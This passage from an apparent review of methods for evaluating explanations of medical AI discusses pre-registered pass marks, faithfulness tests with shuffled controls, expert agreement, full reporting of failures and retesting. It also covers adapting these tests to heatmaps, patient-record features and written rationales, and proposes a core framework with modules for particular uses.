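None of the five proposals sets a numerical pass mark, which is reasonable because a suitable one depends on the disease and on how people will use the explanation. But a developer who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the explanation meets. On the brain scans, the best methods in Jin's study beat their shuffled copies by about 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. The team considered this insufficient, but a company selling one of the methods might have called it a success.

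Developers should therefore publish their limits before testing. In the 100-case example, they might require that accuracy does not fall and that acceptance of wrong advice does not rise by more than 5 percentage points. The explanation would pass on accuracy but fail on wrong advice, because acceptance rose by 25 points. Averaging the two results would hide this failure, so an explanation should have to meet both limits.

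A pass mark for plausibility should depend on independent ratings of the same heatmaps by several experts rather than one expert's opinion, and the report should show how far the experts disagreed. The neurosurgeons who rated heatmaps for Jin and colleagues agreed poorly. Their agreement was 0.528 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.667.

Reports also need to include failures that the developers did not select. The FDA scientists' card has a space for known failures, and CLIX-M has an item for limitations, but a developer can complete either by listing only minor problems. A stronger rule would require developers to report the results of every planned test, a random sample of explanations, and the cases with the worst scores.

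The results apply only to the version the developers tested, because retraining a network can produce very different heatmaps even if its design stays the same. Yang and Liu recommend repeat audits and continuous monitoring for drift in both the model and its explanations.

The computed tests are easy enough to rerun after every update. A new reader study would be needed only if the explanations or the AI's error rate changed beyond preset limits, or if the company redesigned the display. The card should identify the versions of the model and the explanation software so that a hospital can check whether the card's results are still current.

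### Heatmaps, patient records and written rationales

Most of these tests were designed for heatmaps. They need some changes for other types of explanation:

| Test | Heatmap | Scores for patient data | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Hide the highlighted areas | Change the top-ranked features to values that such a patient could have | Remove the finding that the text cites |
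| Control | Shuffle the map | Shuffle the ranking of features | Swap in a rationale from another patient with the same diagnosis |
| Realistic variation | Scanner, dose and position | Measurement error and missing tests | Repeated runs and rewording of the question |
| Main extra risk | It shows where but not what | Doctors may mistake a correlation for a cause | Fluent text may convince doctors whether or not it is true |

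Hiding a value in a patient's record means replacing it with another, and a careless replacement can create an impossible patient, such as a newborn with an adult's average weight. The test then measures how the model handles unrealistic data. When features overlap, as when two blood tests carry nearly the same information, SHAP may divide the credit between them arbitrarily. Yang and Liu recommend grouping such features. They also recommend recalculating the scores on many random resamples of the patients, so that the report can include a margin of error for each score.

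Their own worked example tests fidelity weakly, by comparing the accuracy of a simple decision tree with that of the original model, which predicts whether bowel cancer will return. Two models can be equally accurate but rely on different features, so the tree may not show how the model reaches its predictions. The example also shows doctors how much the predicted risk would fall if a blood measurement were lower. A doctor could take this as advice to lower the measurement, although the model has learned only that the measurement and the risk tend to go together.

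CLIX-M creates a different problem for patient records because it recommends that dashboards show only highly relevant features that clinicians can act on. It gives length of hospital stay as an example of a feature that is usually less useful, since doctors can't act on it. But if length of stay raised a patient's score more than any other feature, a dashboard that omitted it would misrepresent the model. A dashboard could show actionable features first and still include the others.

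Written rationales need the most new work. Dagnaw and colleagues write that earlier surveys largely underexplored the role of vision-language models in explaining biomedical AI. A rationale has no importance values to rank, so developers should first break it into separate statements. For "there is a pneumothorax because the lung edge is visible", they need to check whether the edge is visible and whether the model relied on it. An expert can check the first, and developers can test the second by editing the edge out of the film and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

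Evaluators can also add a cue that the model should ignore, such as a chest drain or a sentence in the request that suggests a diagnosis. If the cue changes the diagnosis but the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has left out a cause of the diagnosis.

A reader study of written rationales needs cases where the diagnosis is right but the reasons are wrong, as in the GPT-4 experiment. A study that varied only the diagnosis could not show whether clinicians check the reasons.

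Intrinsically interpretable models need the same core tests. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of such models, also includes the amount of computing required and performance in new settings among its criteria.

### Whether one framework can fit every use

Explanations serve such different purposes that a single set of tests might suit none of them. Hedström and colleagues argue that evaluation has to fit the application, data, model and users. Lago and colleagues point out that a good explanation for detecting breast cancer may not be good for finding polyps during a live endoscopy. Shanklin and colleagues showed that even two valid faithfulness scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, because they test different claims about the model.

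A unified framework would work best as a common core with modules for particular uses. The core would require evaluators to state what each explanation is claimed to show, test its faithfulness with controls, test it under realistic variation, fix pass marks in advance, report results in full and by patient group, and retest. The claim would determine which faithfulness score to use. Modules would add tests for each type of explanation and each kind of user. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 imaging studies, already matches recommended evaluations to the clinical situation, the type of scan and the urgency of the diagnosis.

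An engineer who uses heatmaps to look for shortcuts would need the core of the framework and a test with planted shortcuts, but no reader study. Software for emergency departments would need to meet a time limit, which would rule out a method that takes 37 minutes. An explanation for patients would need a test of whether patients understand it correctly.

Developers may also choose only the modules they expect to pass. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) drew on Jin's criteria and asked medical professionals to rate Grad-CAM and LIME explanations for clinical relevance, coherence and trust. Grad-CAM was rated higher than LIME on coherence and trust. These ratings cannot establish that either method was truthful, which Jin's team requires before anyone relies on plausibility.

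Loose wording has a similar effect. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar prediction in people with diabetes, describes its evaluation as aligned with CLIX-M. It treats using post-hoc explanation methods as meeting a principle of transparency, so adding an explanation counts towards evaluating it. It also concludes from clinicians' reviews and published research that the patterns the model found in patient data reflect real mechanisms and not coincidence, but neither source can establish this.

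The framework should choose which evaluation modules apply based on who will see the explanation. If a clinician will see it while making a diagnosis, its developers should have to measure how it affects the clinician's decisions. Otherwise a company could avoid a reader study by claiming only that its heatmap is "for information", even though the heatmap might still make clinicians more confident.
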